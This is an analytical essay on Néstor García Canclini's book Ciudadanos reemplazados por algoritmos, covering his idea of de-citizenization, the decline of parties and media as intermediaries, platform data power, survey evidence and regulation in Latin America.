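# Néstor García Canclini's argument in Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos

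## The book, its origins and its central claim

*Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos* (2019), in English *Citizens Replaced by Algorithms*, is a Spanish-language essay by the Argentine-born anthropologist Néstor García Canclini. It examines what has happened to citizenship, mainly in Latin America, now that political parties and trade unions have lost much of the public's trust and a few technology corporations hold detailed records of how people live. He argues that citizens have lost much of what citizenship was supposed to give them, a loss he calls *desciudadanización*, or de-citizenization. A few pages into the introduction, he warns readers not to take the title to mean that machines have taken over.

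### An anthropologist of consumption

García Canclini comes from La Plata and trained as a philosopher, earning doctorates from the university there and from Paris Nanterre. After the Argentine military coup of 1976 he went into exile in Mexico, where he still lives and teaches. In a pandemic-era interview with the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, titled *Néstor García Canclini*, he recalled that he had never done fieldwork before he arrived there. He started in the state of Michoacán, among Purépecha artisans, and found that they designed their work with tourists and city buyers in mind. They knew that a mask worn at a village festival would end up on the wall of a modern apartment. He developed a habit of following things from their making through their sale to their use. His later book *Culturas híbridas* (Hybrid Cultures) argued that modernity in Latin America lives alongside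 traditions rather than replacing them, so "replaced" is an unexpected word in the title of *Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos*.

In his 1995 article "El consumo sirve para pensar" ("Consumption Is Good for Thinking"), García Canclini argued that when people choose goods, they also decide what they consider publicly valuable and how they fit into society or stand out from it. Critics of mass culture had treated shopping and television as the opposite of citizenship, driven by impulse and manipulation. In his view, people were answering many of their questions as citizens, such as where they belong, who represents their interests and how they can find things out, more through private consumption and the mass media than through the abstract rules of democracy.

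In the 2019 book, García Canclini writes that this phrase is no longer so easy to sustain. He still holds that consumption is more than compulsion, but the position of the person choosing has changed. Companies and political parties have learned to fit their offers to the habits of each group, and connected devices increasingly bring products to consumers who once had to seek them out. A choice reveals less about what the chooser thinks if somebody else has arranged the options in advance.

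### CALAS and the editions

The book came out of a fellowship at CALAS, the Maria Sibylla Merian Center for Advanced Latin American Studies. CALAS has its main seat at the University of Guadalajara in Mexico, with branches at the University of Costa Rica, FLACSO in Ecuador and the National University of General San Martín in Argentina. Its partners are the German universities of Bielefeld, Kassel, Hannover and Jena, and Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research funds the centre. The book belongs to the CALAS series "Afrontar las crisis desde América Latina" ("Facing the crises from Latin America"). The directors want the series to reach beyond academic readers and to look for ways of dealing with crises as well as describing them, which partly explains why the book has so many open questions for the reader and so little technical apparatus.

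The book's copyright page gives a first edition of 2019, but Bielefeld University Press, an imprint of the German publisher transcript, lists publication in 2020. Renée de la Torre (2021), in a review also titled *Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos*, notes that she presented the book at the Guadalajara International Book Fair on 7 December 2019. UNSAM Edita, the press of the General San Martín university, issued a digital edition in Argentina in 2020. The Bielefeld edition has a Creative Commons licence (BY-ND 4.0) that lets anyone copy and share the text with credit but requires separate permission to adapt or translate it.

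A German translation appeared in 2021 as *Demokratie im digitalen Kapitalismus* (Democracy in Digital Capitalism), with the replacement of citizens by algorithms moved to the subtitle. The publisher's summary presents the argument in the context of the forced digitalisation of the Covid-19 pandemic, but García Canclini wrote the original before the pandemic, when Brexit, Trump, Bolsonaro and the French yellow vests were in the news. The summary also describes algorithms as controlling people's opinions and behaviour. The Spanish introduction is more precise about who holds the power. It describes algorithms as capturing opinions and behaviour, which then become subordinate to globalised corporations.

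### The citizenship that people are losing

García Canclini measures the loss of citizenship against the liberalism that his generation learned in the second half of the twentieth century. In that account, people had and exercised citizenship because they belonged to a community living in a territory. Birth in Argentina, Brazil or France gave a person the right to live and move about there, go to school, work, and deal with fellow citizens and foreigners under national laws. Governments, parties and unions supposedly guaranteed these rights, and were also where people could fight for changes.

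García Canclini immediately lists the exclusions from citizenship. States left Indigenous communities out or assimilated them by force. Women could not vote in most countries until the mid-twentieth century, and they still hold few important positions. In Latin America, military coups repeatedly ended democratic life altogether, although people experienced them as interruptions, after which they could imagine themselves as citizens again.

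These exclusions complicate the idea of "loss", because a community that never enjoyed full citizenship cannot lose it in the way a unionised factory worker can. García Canclini partly concedes this when he writes that being a citizen no longer means what it once was "or was imagined" to be. Many Latin Americans lost the promise of full citizenship, which they could invoke against a government that failed to keep it. That loss is real, but it differs from losing rights in daily use, and he does not always distinguish the two. He credits liberalism with contributing more than any other political philosophy to independent institutions and a plural public sphere, but criticises liberal parties for not understanding what corporations and new media did to both.

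García Canclini defines de-citizenization as "a loss, or several, of the classic sense" of citizenship, but he denies that civic activity disappears. A person can reject the parties, for example, and still commit to a feminist, neighbourhood or student movement. He writes that the book's title does not imply that technological change devours citizenship, nor does it excuse anyone from looking at the political causes of disaffection, such as corrupt parties, their elitist leaderships and the breakdown of the usual ways of building consensus. Algorithms are not on his later list of the three causes that people most often cite, which are parties cut off from their base, commercialised media, and a sense that the authorities do not listen.

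García Canclini uses "de-citizenization" broadly. He describes emigration as another way of ceasing to be a citizen. The most radical form, in his view, is the murder of people who claim rights and the hiding of their bodies in unmarked graves. Because the term includes losses that don't depend on digital technology, the essay is more than a complaint about Facebook, but readers have to work out each time whether the thing lost is a vote that counts, a party that listens, a secure job or a life.

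### The argument in outline

García Canclini never sets out his case in numbered steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Parties, unions, states and the mass media used to carry people's demands to those who govern, a task known as mediation. They now do it badly or have stopped.
2. Corporations that hold data about people, above all Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon (GAFA for short), have taken over much of the vacated place.
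3. People can neither see how these corporations work nor effectively contest what they do. The algorithms are opaque, while the users' own lives are transparent to the companies.
4. Precarity, meaning work and life without lasting contracts, social protection or a predictable future, weakens people's capacity to organise, and it does so first among the young.
5. Citizens are therefore losing citizenship in its classic sense, though not entirely, since some groups reinvent themselves and win partial battles.

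The first premise would explain much of de-citizenization even without Google. García Canclini acknowledges this by calling the age of television its "prehistory". The second and third premises therefore have to explain something that the decay of parties does not, and the argument relies mostly on the third to do so. Voters can throw out a bad government, and members can leave a union or take it over, but people have no comparable recourse against a company that has its headquarters abroad and whose workings they cannot inspect. After listing such troubles in the introduction, García Canclini asks to whom people are supposed to complain. If they could complain to effective regulators or courts, the third premise would be considerably weaker, even if the companies stayed just as large.

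The fourth premise concerns insecure work, which would make a movement harder to sustain whatever the media were like. The premise therefore has less to do with how citizenship was lost than with the chances of re-citizenizing politics, García Canclini's term for recovering civic agency, often outside the parties.

The book's conclusion is much weaker than its title, since a reader could accept all five steps of the argument and still deny that anything has replaced citizens.

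### Essay and montage

García Canclini writes that no single researcher could document everything that bears on citizenship today, so he picks scenes and actors that are "expressive" of Latin American processes and of countries with close ties to the region. He takes figures from opinion surveys and national statistics, and accounts of daily life from ethnographies, including research he did with colleagues among young artists and other creative workers in Mexico City and Madrid. He draws many of the recent cases from newspapers and most of the theory from other scholars.

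García Canclini calls the book an essay, partly in the experimental sense of trying, failing and correcting, and partly in the sense used by the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, for whom an essay shows a thing's complexity because the thing cannot be explained. He also uses montage, a term from film and art, setting out fragments with partial interpretations and leaving the reader to help build the larger picture. He does not define all his terms at the start, because he prefers to watch how people use them in conflicts. In one of his examples, feminists and a movement led by men were arguing over who should stand where at a 2019 march in Buenos Aires. A girl of about sixteen settled the argument with "Varones atrás, machos afuera" (men at the back, machos out), a distinction that the academics present had not drawn.

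In the first chapter, García Canclini uses montage to set side by side the Brazilian lorry drivers who paralysed the movement of goods in May 2018 and called for military intervention, the French yellow vests who blocked roads over the price of diesel, and the Mexicans who drill into pipelines to steal fuel. He asks why so many of these upheavals happen along routes of transport and communication. His stated hypothesis is that, in very different countries, elites and ordinary people alike no longer know how to make a society together.

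A single counterexample can refute a universal claim, and García Canclini uses criminal networks that exploit stolen data to refute the idea that algorithms operate independently of the people who use them. Ethnography can show the steps by which someone gives up on a political party. But he chose his cases because they express the process he had in mind, so they cannot show how common it is. He also rarely compares places where only one suspected cause is present, so we cannot tell how much of the damage is due to parties, television, platforms or insecure work.

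The surveys fill only part of this gap. García Canclini reproduces 2018 figures from Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion poll, in which 48% of Latin Americans preferred democracy to any other form of government. The highest national figure, 75%, came from Venezuela, whose government he accuses of distorting democratic methods. A Venezuelan who gave that answer may have been endorsing the government or condemning it, and the percentage doesn't show which. García Canclini himself makes the general point that surveys do not record the conditions that give an answer its meaning.

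García Canclini's montage is also in some tension with his own standards. He objects to "populism" because commentators apply it to Berlusconi, Chávez, Trump and López Obrador alike, until it explains nothing. Yet his concept of de-citizenization has to cover Trump voters, yellow vests and fuel thieves. He sees the danger and acknowledges that their national contexts and interests diverge. He says they share the historical moment, a distance from parties and unions, and the use of mobile phones and informal networks to organise. These are fair resemblances, but they do not establish a common cause.

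### How the book was presented and received

De la Torre's review began as her speech at the Guadalajara launch and appeared in *Alteridades*, an anthropology journal published by the university where García Canclini teaches, so it is a friendly reading. She opens with the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp, rather than where he dropped them, because the light is better there. She argues that scholars likewise keep looking for citizenship in squares, polling stations and civic organisations, where classic theories make it easier to see, although much of the debate and activism has moved to digital networks. García Canclini looks for it in those networks. The abstract of her manuscript, *Reseña del libro Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos*, adds that anthropology cannot stand aside while the making and consumption of culture move online.

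De la Torre states the central claim more strongly than the book does. She says García Canclini concludes that algorithms "cause" de-citizenization, and supports this with a sentence from his introduction about the future of capitalism. That sentence names four things, only one of which involves algorithms: constant exposure to unemployment, insecurity from violence, submission to algorithmic governmentality (the steering of conduct through automated correlation of data) and the misrule of mafias. But her manuscript's abstract leaves open whether the digital era will lead to more participation or shrink what little decision-making power citizens have.

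De la Torre also gives an example that counters her own pessimism. While she was writing, a Chilean feminist theatre group's song and dance, *Un violador en tu camino* (A Rapist in Your Path), spread from Valparaíso through social networks, and in less than a week women were performing it in streets and public buildings abroad. She takes this as proof that people can turn the networks into civic territory, but admits that she cannot tell whether it will bring lasting change.

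The book's readers in Brazil also included communication scholars. *How to be a citizen* (Rocha, 2020) treats it as an essay on citizenship under global and digital capitalism. A Portuguese-language review of the book focuses on young people, whom these changes cut off from politics and leave without hope.

In an interview with Pesquisa FAPESP, García Canclini himself presented the book as the outcome of research under way at CALAS since 2015 on how cultural institutions are changing in an age of electronic development. He defended universities, public hospitals, parliaments and courts, saying that critics of neoliberalism cannot do without these institutions, even where corruption has damaged them. He also asked whether apps will replace institutions and answered, "I don't think so, but it needs to be studied."

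## How parties, states and television lost their role as intermediaries

García Canclini defends parliaments and courts, but he thinks the organisations that used to carry people's demands to them have mostly stopped doing so. People usually attribute this to elitist parties, commercial media and authorities who do not listen.

García Canclini's evidence for the first two reasons comes partly from conversations. A few weeks before Mexico's 2018 elections, he asked a pollster who cared about citizens. The pollster said politicians used to seem interested in people only as voters, and now seemed interested mainly in fighting each other for office. An Argentine communication scholar told him that the media address viewers as customers even in political analysis programmes, because ratings bring in advertisers. For the third reason, he cites "que se vayan todos" (they should all go), which Argentines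 shouted during the 2001 financial collapse.

García Canclini also cites falling turnout in Spain, Italy, Peru and elsewhere in 2017 and 2018, but this evidence is shaky. Spain held no general election in either year. The 75% turnout that he dates to April 2018, and treats as an exception, was in the April 2019 election.

Another cause that comes up throughout the book is that governments handed economic decisions to trade agreements, international agencies and creditors. García Canclini thinks that much of what people call the crisis of democracy is this transfer of power. When officials in Washington or Brussels make the decisions that voters want changed, even an honest and attentive party can fail those voters, and a party that has lost touch won't achieve much by going back to its base.

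García Canclini doesn't excuse the parties. He quotes the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos on Lula, the Brazilian president from the Workers' Party, who governed through the old system of deals with the right. Lula's party did not reform taxes, the political system or the media when it had the legitimacy to do so.

### From television viewers to monitorial citizens

Television had weakened political parties before anyone used social networks. As it displaced the press, debate moved from squares and streets to the screen, politicians drifted away from their voters, and party organisations lost their place between the two. García Canclini follows the Argentine political scientist Oscar Landi, who wrote in 1991 about "videopolitics", or politics conducted mainly on television. Landi thought it favoured catch-all parties with little ideology, which grew out of trust in a leader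 or a style. One of his examples was Carlos Menem, then president of Argentina, who was friends with artists and athletes and could imitate people from different walks of life. Viewers of this kind of politics wait for events and exceptional individuals, and pay less attention to political programmes.

García Canclini cautions that politicians staged rituals for centuries before television, and that viewers can enjoy a show while knowing which facts affect them. But he insists that an active viewer is not the same as a citizen.

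The damage also varied by country. He writes that parties in Chile and Uruguay kept their capacity to mediate, while the weaker parties of Argentina and Colombia came to depend on the media. In October 2019, after he had finished the book, Chilean students protested against a rise in transport fares, and the protests grew into demands for a new constitution. Rocha connects the protests with the book's questions and quotes a press report that the political class as a whole seemed to be the target. This suggests that many Chileans did not think the parties were representing their demands, which supports his general premise but weakens his account of Chile.

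People who had given up on government offices, parties and unions took their complaints to radio and television, seeking services, justice, compensation or simply some attention. The communication scholar Rosalía Winocur called them "media citizens". The Argentine critic Beatriz Sarlo had explained in 1994 that television attracts people because it is fast and looks transparent, while institutions are slow and their procedures are complicated enough to make people despair. She also pointed out that institutions can't exist without those procedures.

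Researchers found that listeners to some of these programmes went on to form self-help groups and neighbourhood associations. The political theorist John Keane called these groups "micro public spheres", although he thought their attention stayed on the present. Winocur wondered whether the programmes put real pressure on officials or revived an older dependence, like that of a patient on the family doctor. She also asked whether they restored a hierarchy, with politicians and academics as first-class citizens and street vendors as second-class ones. A presenter can put a caller on air within minutes but has no duty to follow up the case, and callers cannot vote presenters out.

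On the internet, people also began to watch each other. The communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi describes a "monitorial" citizen, who is both monitor and voyeur. The Mexican researcher Raúl Trejo gives the example of a person who follows colleagues, a few neighbours, a member of parliament and the president on Twitter. Anyone with a phone can film an official taking a bribe. But other people can film the phone's owner too, and companies can combine the records of what people do and use the results to steer them.

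In the text, García Canclini uses "monitorial" for citizens who watch, but the chapter's title uses *monitorizados*, citizens whom others monitor. Rocha keeps only the second meaning when she describes a shift from media citizens to monitored citizens, which she counts as a further loss. The book's account is more mixed, since a neighbour who films a bribe has a power that the radio caller never had.

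García Canclini calls the television age the "prehistory" of de-citizenization. By the end of that age, many people had already lost political parties as a channel and had to work out whether the media that took over included, excluded or just pacified them. Social networks increased these ambiguities. They also collected data on each user, which television stations had not done with their viewers.

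### Evangelical churches in Brazil

Where the state withdrew, people needed food and work as well as someone to speak for them. García Canclini takes his main example from Lamia Oualalou, a Franco-Moroccan journalist who studied how evangelical churches took root in the poorest parts of Brazil while the Catholic Church and the left pulled back. When she asked people why they went to church, they talked about singing, making friends and having somewhere to leave their children, and didn't mention theology. If someone lost a job, other members searched until they found them a new one, and if someone had no food, they gave them rice. Oualalou also blames the left, which she thinks abandoned these people and looked down on them.

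The pastors preached a "theology of prosperity", in which believers are entitled to health and a good material life now if they belong to the church, pay and pray. Oualalou observes that this works to some extent, because people who stop drinking spend less and work more and better. Believers also scale the promises down, taking a pastor's promise of a Cadillac to mean a steadier job or a decent mortgage.

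The churches also had their own media. Edir Macedo, the bishop of the Universal Church, owns Brazil's second television network. In the 2018 presidential campaign, Jair Bolsonaro was the only candidate who refused to join the last television debate, and Macedo's network broadcast an interview with him at the same time.

All this makes a good case that churches supplied what the state did not, but the case about the election is weaker. It rests mostly on an interview with one journalist, and García Canclini gives no audience figures when he writes that millions of poor Brazilians listen only to evangelical stations. Evangelicals were also a minority of the electorate, so they could not have elected Bolsonaro alone. García Canclini says he is not trying to explain Bolsonaro's victory.

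Providing for people is also different from mediating for them. Church members found each other work, and Macedo's network carried a candidate's message to believers. To replace a party, the churches would also have had to take the demands of the poor to the government. Evangelical legislators sit in Brazil's Congress, but García Canclini does not examine what they ask for there in this part of the book.

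### Stolen fuel in Mexico

In Mexico, thieves known as *huachicoleros* drill into fuel pipelines and resell what they take. Early in 2019, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador closed pipelines to stop them and moved the fuel in lorries under army guard. Central Mexico ran short of fuel, and drivers queued for up to six hours. On 18 January, residents of Tlahuelilpan, two hours from the capital, pierced a pipeline, and petrol shot 30 metres into the air. As word spread, hundreds of people arrived with cans and other containers. The mood was festive at first, but about two hours later the fuel caught fire. García Canclini puts the death toll at more than 129, and later counts reached 137.

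García Canclini relies on the anthropologist Claudio Lomnitz to explain why so many people joined in the thefts. Lomnitz compares the pipelines to Mexico's toll motorways, which cross poor districts but have no entrances there, so residents can only watch the wealth go by. Thieves had opened more than 11,000 holes in the pipelines, and the slang for this, "milking" and "drinking through a straw", suggests the pleasure of getting something normally out of reach. Lomnitz thought the government could end the theft without violence only by spending public money along the pipelines. But it was already paying for the lorries and a larger army, and counting on oil to provide the money.

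García Canclini concludes that planned thefts, ordinary residents' complicity with criminal gangs and clashes with soldiers are "anti-State strategies". He adds that in Mexico and Central America the gangs provide "social services" where public bodies take no interest.

García Canclini's own evidence complicates this reading. He reports López Obrador's statement that employees of Pemex, the state oil company, were responsible for 80% of the stolen fuel. If that is right, excluded villagers had only a small part in the theft. People who turn up with buckets because a neighbour called also do not seem to be pursuing a strategy against the state. But Tlahuelilpan does show how little a public company meant to people who lived beside its pipeline and got nothing from it.

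### Consented submission

García Canclini uses the term "consented submission" for the way large groups respond to everyday troubles by accepting authoritarian answers, including right-wing economics, xenophobia and a military presence in the streets. He thinks people reach these positions together, through shared hopes and fears, rather than by weighing their options alone. He also notes that others responded to the state's absence with barter, community currencies, human rights groups and neighbourhood self-defence.

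García Canclini rejects media manipulation as a sufficient explanation. Communication researchers discredited the theory of the manipulated masses in the 1970s, he writes, but the power of the media and the networks has tempted journalists and political scientists to revive it. The theory covers what broadcasters, churches, politicians and cartels do to people, but leaves out what people get from them. He has a similar objection to the Brazilian sociologist Carlos Eduardo Martins, who described a "fascist-liberal" order after the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. In Martins's account, this order kept the forms of democracy but used limited doses of violence to restrict political competition. García Canclini finds this more sophisticated than the usual accounts, but says it does not explain why workers who once backed progressive parties now approve of policies that dispossess them.

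García Canclini objects to the word "populism" partly because commentators apply it to very different leaders. It also suggests that leaders and masses keep repeating the same relationship, although leaders now work in conditions that did not exist when people compared Mussolini with Perón. And it puts the blame on the leader, so nobody needs to ask what the voters think. He concludes that appeals to rational individuals to protect democratic coexistence will not work on people whose problem is survival.

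In this chapter, García Canclini writes about people who consent to authoritarian politics, and he connects this consent with digital platforms later. A Portuguese-language review of the book makes that connection too early when it describes citizens who consent to submit to electronic capitalism.

The word "submission" is also questionable, because it implies that people give up more than they gain. Oualalou's believer who stopped drinking and found a job might well disagree. Where the temple is the only place offering help, "consent" may overstate how freely people choose it.

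### What the surveys measure

Latinobarómetro found 48% support for democracy in 2018, the lowest since 2001, according to GZERO Media's *Democracia in Decline?* Support was 34% in Brazil and Honduras, and 28% in Guatemala and El Salvador.

García Canclini also writes that a third of Latin Americans held authoritarian positions in 1995 and that the share had grown to two thirds in some countries by 2018. He appears to have counted everyone who did not say they preferred democracy, which in Brazil was 66% of respondents. But that group includes people who said the type of regime makes no difference to people like them, as well as those who said an authoritarian government may be preferable in some circumstances. The book prints the wording of these answers under its chart, but the chart shows only the share who preferred democracy.

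In the 2023 poll, support for democracy again stood at 48%, the level that had worried García Canclini. The news site Monitoreamos reported that 28% of the Latin Americans polled were indifferent and only 17% preferred an authoritarian government.

Indifference can still do harm. Mediabanco (2024) reported that 53% would accept a non-democratic government if it solved their problems. In the same poll, according to the Chilean outlet TVR, 52% preferred democracy. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some people prefer democracy but would give it up to have their problems solved. This fits "consented submission" better than the book's own statistic does.

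Support for democracy was 52% in the newest poll, from 2026. Murayama (2026), in *Latinobarómetro*, compares this with 63% in 2010 and sees a more authoritarian citizenry. Infobae's *El apoyo a la democracia se recupera en América Latina* (2026) compares it with the low of 48% to 49% between 2018 and 2023 and describes a recovery. Both use correct figures, but support is at the same level as in 2024.

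Support for democracy has moved in different directions across countries since the book's chart. Ecuadorinmediato's *Ecuador está entre los países de América Latina con menor apoyo* (2026) reports 73% support in Argentina, up from 59% in 2018, and 43% in Ecuador, down from 50%. Uruguay is at 64%, slightly above its 2018 figure, although Rijo (2026), in *En Uruguay cae el apoyo al sistema democrático, según informe del Latinobarómetro*, reports a fall since the previous poll. Argentina's lead is hard to reconcile with the view that strong parties and support for democracy go together, since García Canclini counts its parties among the fragile ones.

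Other results from 2026 bear more directly on mediation. Murayama reports that 40% of Latin Americans, and 46% of Mexicans, think democracy can work without political parties. CNN Chile's *Ninguna democracia de América Latina está consolidada* (2026) reports that the pollsters found a deep crisis of political representation, and Infobae reports that the state is losing legitimacy even as support for democracy recovers. Americas Quarterly's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. These findings support the premise that people feel badly represented much more than the idea that most people have turned against democracy.

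### Whether states can regulate the corporations

García Canclini argues that liberal and even social democratic parties have failed to pass laws against the abuses of large corporations. He makes an exception for Europe and its General Data Protection Regulation, which limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. He wrongly writes that the European Parliament approved it in April 2018 and that it applied from 30 May. Parliament approved it in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018, which gave companies two years to prepare.

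García Canclini writes that Latin American governments behave as if mobile phones and the technology giants had never arrived. He says there is ample evidence that Google favours its own products and that Facebook's companies monopolise social networks, "but the laws do not change". This was too sweeping even in 2019, because Argentina had had a data protection law since 2000 and Brazil had passed one on the European model in August 2018.

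Brazil has since gone much further. Under a 2014 law, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that this protected people too little. A platform can now be liable if it ignores a notice about unlawful content, although liability for defamation still requires a court order. The court presumes that platforms are responsible for paid advertisements and posts spread by bots. Companies must also keep a representative in Brazil, which partly answers García Canclini's question about whom people can complain to. The court had already enforced that duty in 2024, when it blocked the social network X for more than a month until the company paid its fines and named a representative.

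In September 2025 Brazil also adopted a law on children's safety online, which forbids companies to profile minors for advertising. The bill had been in Congress since 2022. In August 2025 a YouTuber known as Felca published a video about adults who exploit children for views. Tens of millions of people watched it, and both houses passed the bill before the end of the month. Winocur's radio callers also used the media to draw attention to problems, but their calls seldom led to a law.

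Other countries have moved less evenly. Chile published a new data protection law in December 2024, and its main rules are due to apply from 1 December 2026. Peru issued detailed rules for its AI law in September 2025, banning some uses and restricting others according to risk. Mexico replaced its data protection law in March 2025, but it abolished the independent institute that enforced the old one and gave the work to a government ministry.

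States can therefore regulate these companies, at least when the states are as large as Brazil, but it is less clear whether parties can. Brazil's Congress shelved a broad bill on platforms in 2023 after the companies campaigned against it, and judges acted instead. García Canclini complains elsewhere in the book that courts are taking over political disputes, and he could fairly count this as another example. His complaint about monopolies has also held up better than his complaint about the law in general, because Brazil's government did not send Congress a bill on the market power of the largest platforms until September 2025.

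## How platforms take over, and what "replaced" means

A technology company can gain power over people without being elected. Its services are useful and free, so people use them and hand over personal information in return. García Canclini calls this exchange the "bait economy" (*economía de la carnada*), a term he takes from the Brazilian anthropologist Gustavo Lins Ribeiro. Luis Reygadas, another anthropologist he cites, calls such services "false gifts".

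One of the book's examples is Waze, Google's free navigation app. A driver in Mexico City might open it to get home, having accepted the terms of use without reading them. Her phone sends Google her location and speed. Google combines this with data from other drivers, works out which roads are blocked and directs her down a side street. It can also use her movements to choose the advertisements she sees. Google can know where she has been all week, but neither she nor the people who live on that street can find out exactly why the app chose it.

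Scholars call this conversion of behaviour, tastes and opinions into usable data "datafication". García Canclini adds that users work for the company without pay, and he counts even their clicks and hours in front of the screen as labour. He writes, somewhat imprecisely, that Amazon, Facebook and Google earn money by selling information about their customers. Google and Facebook mostly keep the data and sell advertisers the chance to reach particular kinds of people. This suits his argument better, because companies that keep the data also keep the power it gives them.

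García Canclini calls these corporations "clandestine", a word that Latin Americans once used for guerrillas and later for undocumented migrants. Amazon is present in millions of homes, but it is hard to find out where it pays tax. In Spain in 2017, its sales were estimated at €4.2 billion, but it declared only €289 million.

### From surveys to correlations

Suppose Mexico City's planners are deciding where to put a bus lane. They suspect that most of the cars on one avenue come from the eastern suburbs, so they survey drivers. The drivers know who is asking and why, and they can dispute the result. García Canclini uses the word "statistical" for this way of governing, in which governments, parties and companies ask for particular information for particular purposes.

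Waze collects everyone's movements and looks for patterns without needing a hypothesis about the eastern suburbs, and the same records may later serve a purpose that nobody had in mind when the driver set off. The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns call government by such methods "algorithmic governmentality". In the passages that García Canclini quotes, they argue that automated systems can produce knowledge with almost no human intervention and without a prior hypothesis. Citizens then lose the habit of doubting a correlation or asking whether it reflects a cause. Rouvroy and Berns also argue that decisions with legal effects on a person should not rest on automated processing alone.

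The contrast is useful but too simple. García Canclini lists marketing and personalised offers among the purposes of the older, statistical kind of government, but these are the platforms' main business. And even without a hypothesis, somebody at Waze had to decide that the app should save drivers time rather than, say, keep cars away from schools, and the people who live on the side street might well have chosen differently.

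García Canclini also gives an exact starting date for the new stage, in which products come to the consumer. For example, a wristband measures the body's signals and recommends a yoga class or a clinic. He says this stage began on 10 August 2015, when he mistakenly believes Google announced that it was buying Alphabet. Google announced that day that it would create Alphabet as its own parent company. The reorganisation did not join businesses, as he thought, but separated Google from ventures such as Calico, which does health research.

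### Whether platforms steer voters

So far, the driver in our example has lost only the choice of which street to take. García Canclini goes further, claiming that companies and political parties use the same methods to steer voters. His main example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used data from tens of millions of Facebook users for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The case shows that a campaign could get the data, but not that using it changed anyone's vote.

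His figures on bots (automated programs) are no help either. He writes that bots produced 51% of internet traffic in 2012, and describes them as hacking programs and automatic spam. He then says 20% of "this 21%" was neutral and 31% malicious. The "21%" is a slip for 51%, and the other two figures must be shares of all traffic, since they add up to 51. So about two fifths of bot traffic was harmless. His source, Incapsula, was a security company that sold protection against malicious bots. Bot traffic also doesn't measure attempts to persuade people, since it includes programs that index web pages for search engines.

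*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several matters, including the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalties did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

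This finding supports García Canclini's main point, because a ranking that users cannot inspect changed some of their political opinions. It also fits his view that users help to steer themselves, because they chose to follow the activists. But people can change their opinion on Ukraine without changing how they vote.

García Canclini finished the book in July 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he had feeds and search engines in mind rather than chatbots. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models could change people's opinions, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Training the models to persuade and telling them how to argue made them far more persuasive, but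 also tended to make them less accurate.

This result complicates the argument about the bait economy. If a chatbot can persuade strangers almost as well as it persuades people whose habits it knows, protecting personal data will not protect people from persuasion. Whoever trains the chatbot still has power over its users, but that power depends much less on surveillance than García Canclini supposed.

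### What "replaced" means

The title can mean at least three things, and García Canclini does not separate them.

Algorithms may replace citizens as decision-makers. García Canclini quotes the French philosopher Éric Sadin, who fears that statistical results and algorithmic projections are taking over choices people used to make through political deliberation. In our example, residents and councillors once argued over which streets should carry through traffic, and Waze now decides part of this by routing cars. But the council can still close a street or put in speed bumps. Most of the book's examples of lost decisions also involve companies, rather than ministries handing public decisions to software.

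People may also lose their political representation as citizens. A neighbourhood association could take complaints about traffic to the council, but Waze has no similar body where residents are represented. By García Canclini's own account, however, parties and the media had largely stopped conveying such complaints before the platforms took over.

Finally, institutions may come to know citizens only as profiles. Google can record that our driver goes to a hospital every Tuesday without knowing what the visits mean to her. This is the most convincing of the three meanings, because it describes how the systems work whether or not they change anyone's behaviour. It can also be the most dangerous. In February 2019 the Dutch security expert Victor Gevers found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese company that was tracking 2.5 million people in Xinjiang, where the government was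 watching Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In 24 hours the company recorded 6.7 million movements past places such as mosques, hotels and internet cafés.

García Canclini asks how different this is from Latin America's "networks of digital re-education", meaning Google and Amazon. He says that several differences occur to him but doesn't name them. The obvious one is that the Chinese state could send people to a camp, which Google can't do.

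García Canclini qualifies the claim in his title. Towards the end of the sixth chapter he writes, "We are not entirely replaced by algorithms." On the last page he turns the title into a question and answers that the claim is not fake news, but "only one dimension of what is happening".

Some readers have dropped these qualifications. In her review, *García Canclini, Néstor (2020). Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos*, Andrada-Zurita (2023) concludes, much as de la Torre did, that algorithms generate de-citizenization, although she earlier lists the book's three causes and algorithms are not among them. She is right that the book offers lines of inquiry rather than solutions.

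### Apps and institutions

In the seventh chapter, García Canclini asks whether apps are also replacing institutions, and he thinks it can feel as if they are. People used to find company, and a framework for dealing with others, in families, workplaces, churches and unions. Now they can arrange much of this by phone. He recalls a cartoon by the Spanish humorist El Roto in which a teenager, about to touch a screen, says that parents are a mobile app. Messages also give people time to compose an answer and hide what their voices would have revealed.

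An app can find the quickest way to work without helping people understand why they go. People also know that companies intercept what they send. García Canclini writes that empowerment and dispossession go together, and that citizens have to learn to work with this contradiction.

García Canclini's evidence on how people get their news is more hopeful than his introduction, where he says that most people get it on networks that group them with others like them. In the seventh chapter he cites a study by Rosalía Winocur, who found that communication students in Mexico City moved constantly between paper, screens and chats. They knew which sources to use for what, compared them, and looked for a quiet place when a text needed concentration. García Canclini concludes that new media can make people better at noticing connections and exposing corruption.

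Communication students are probably better at this than most people, so we can't infer from the study how the majority reads. But it does show that using social networks doesn't necessarily limit people to others who think like them.

### The dispute with Harari

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari takes the idea of replacement much further. In *Homo Deus* he describes "dataism", a kind of religion whose followers trust the free flow of data as capitalists trusted the invisible hand of the market. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* he argues that people will let algorithms help decide what they study, where they work and whom they marry. He also expects integrated networks of machines to outperform individuals; self-driving cars, for example, could all adopt a new traffic rule at the same moment. Workers may then have to struggle against irrelevance rather than exploitation.

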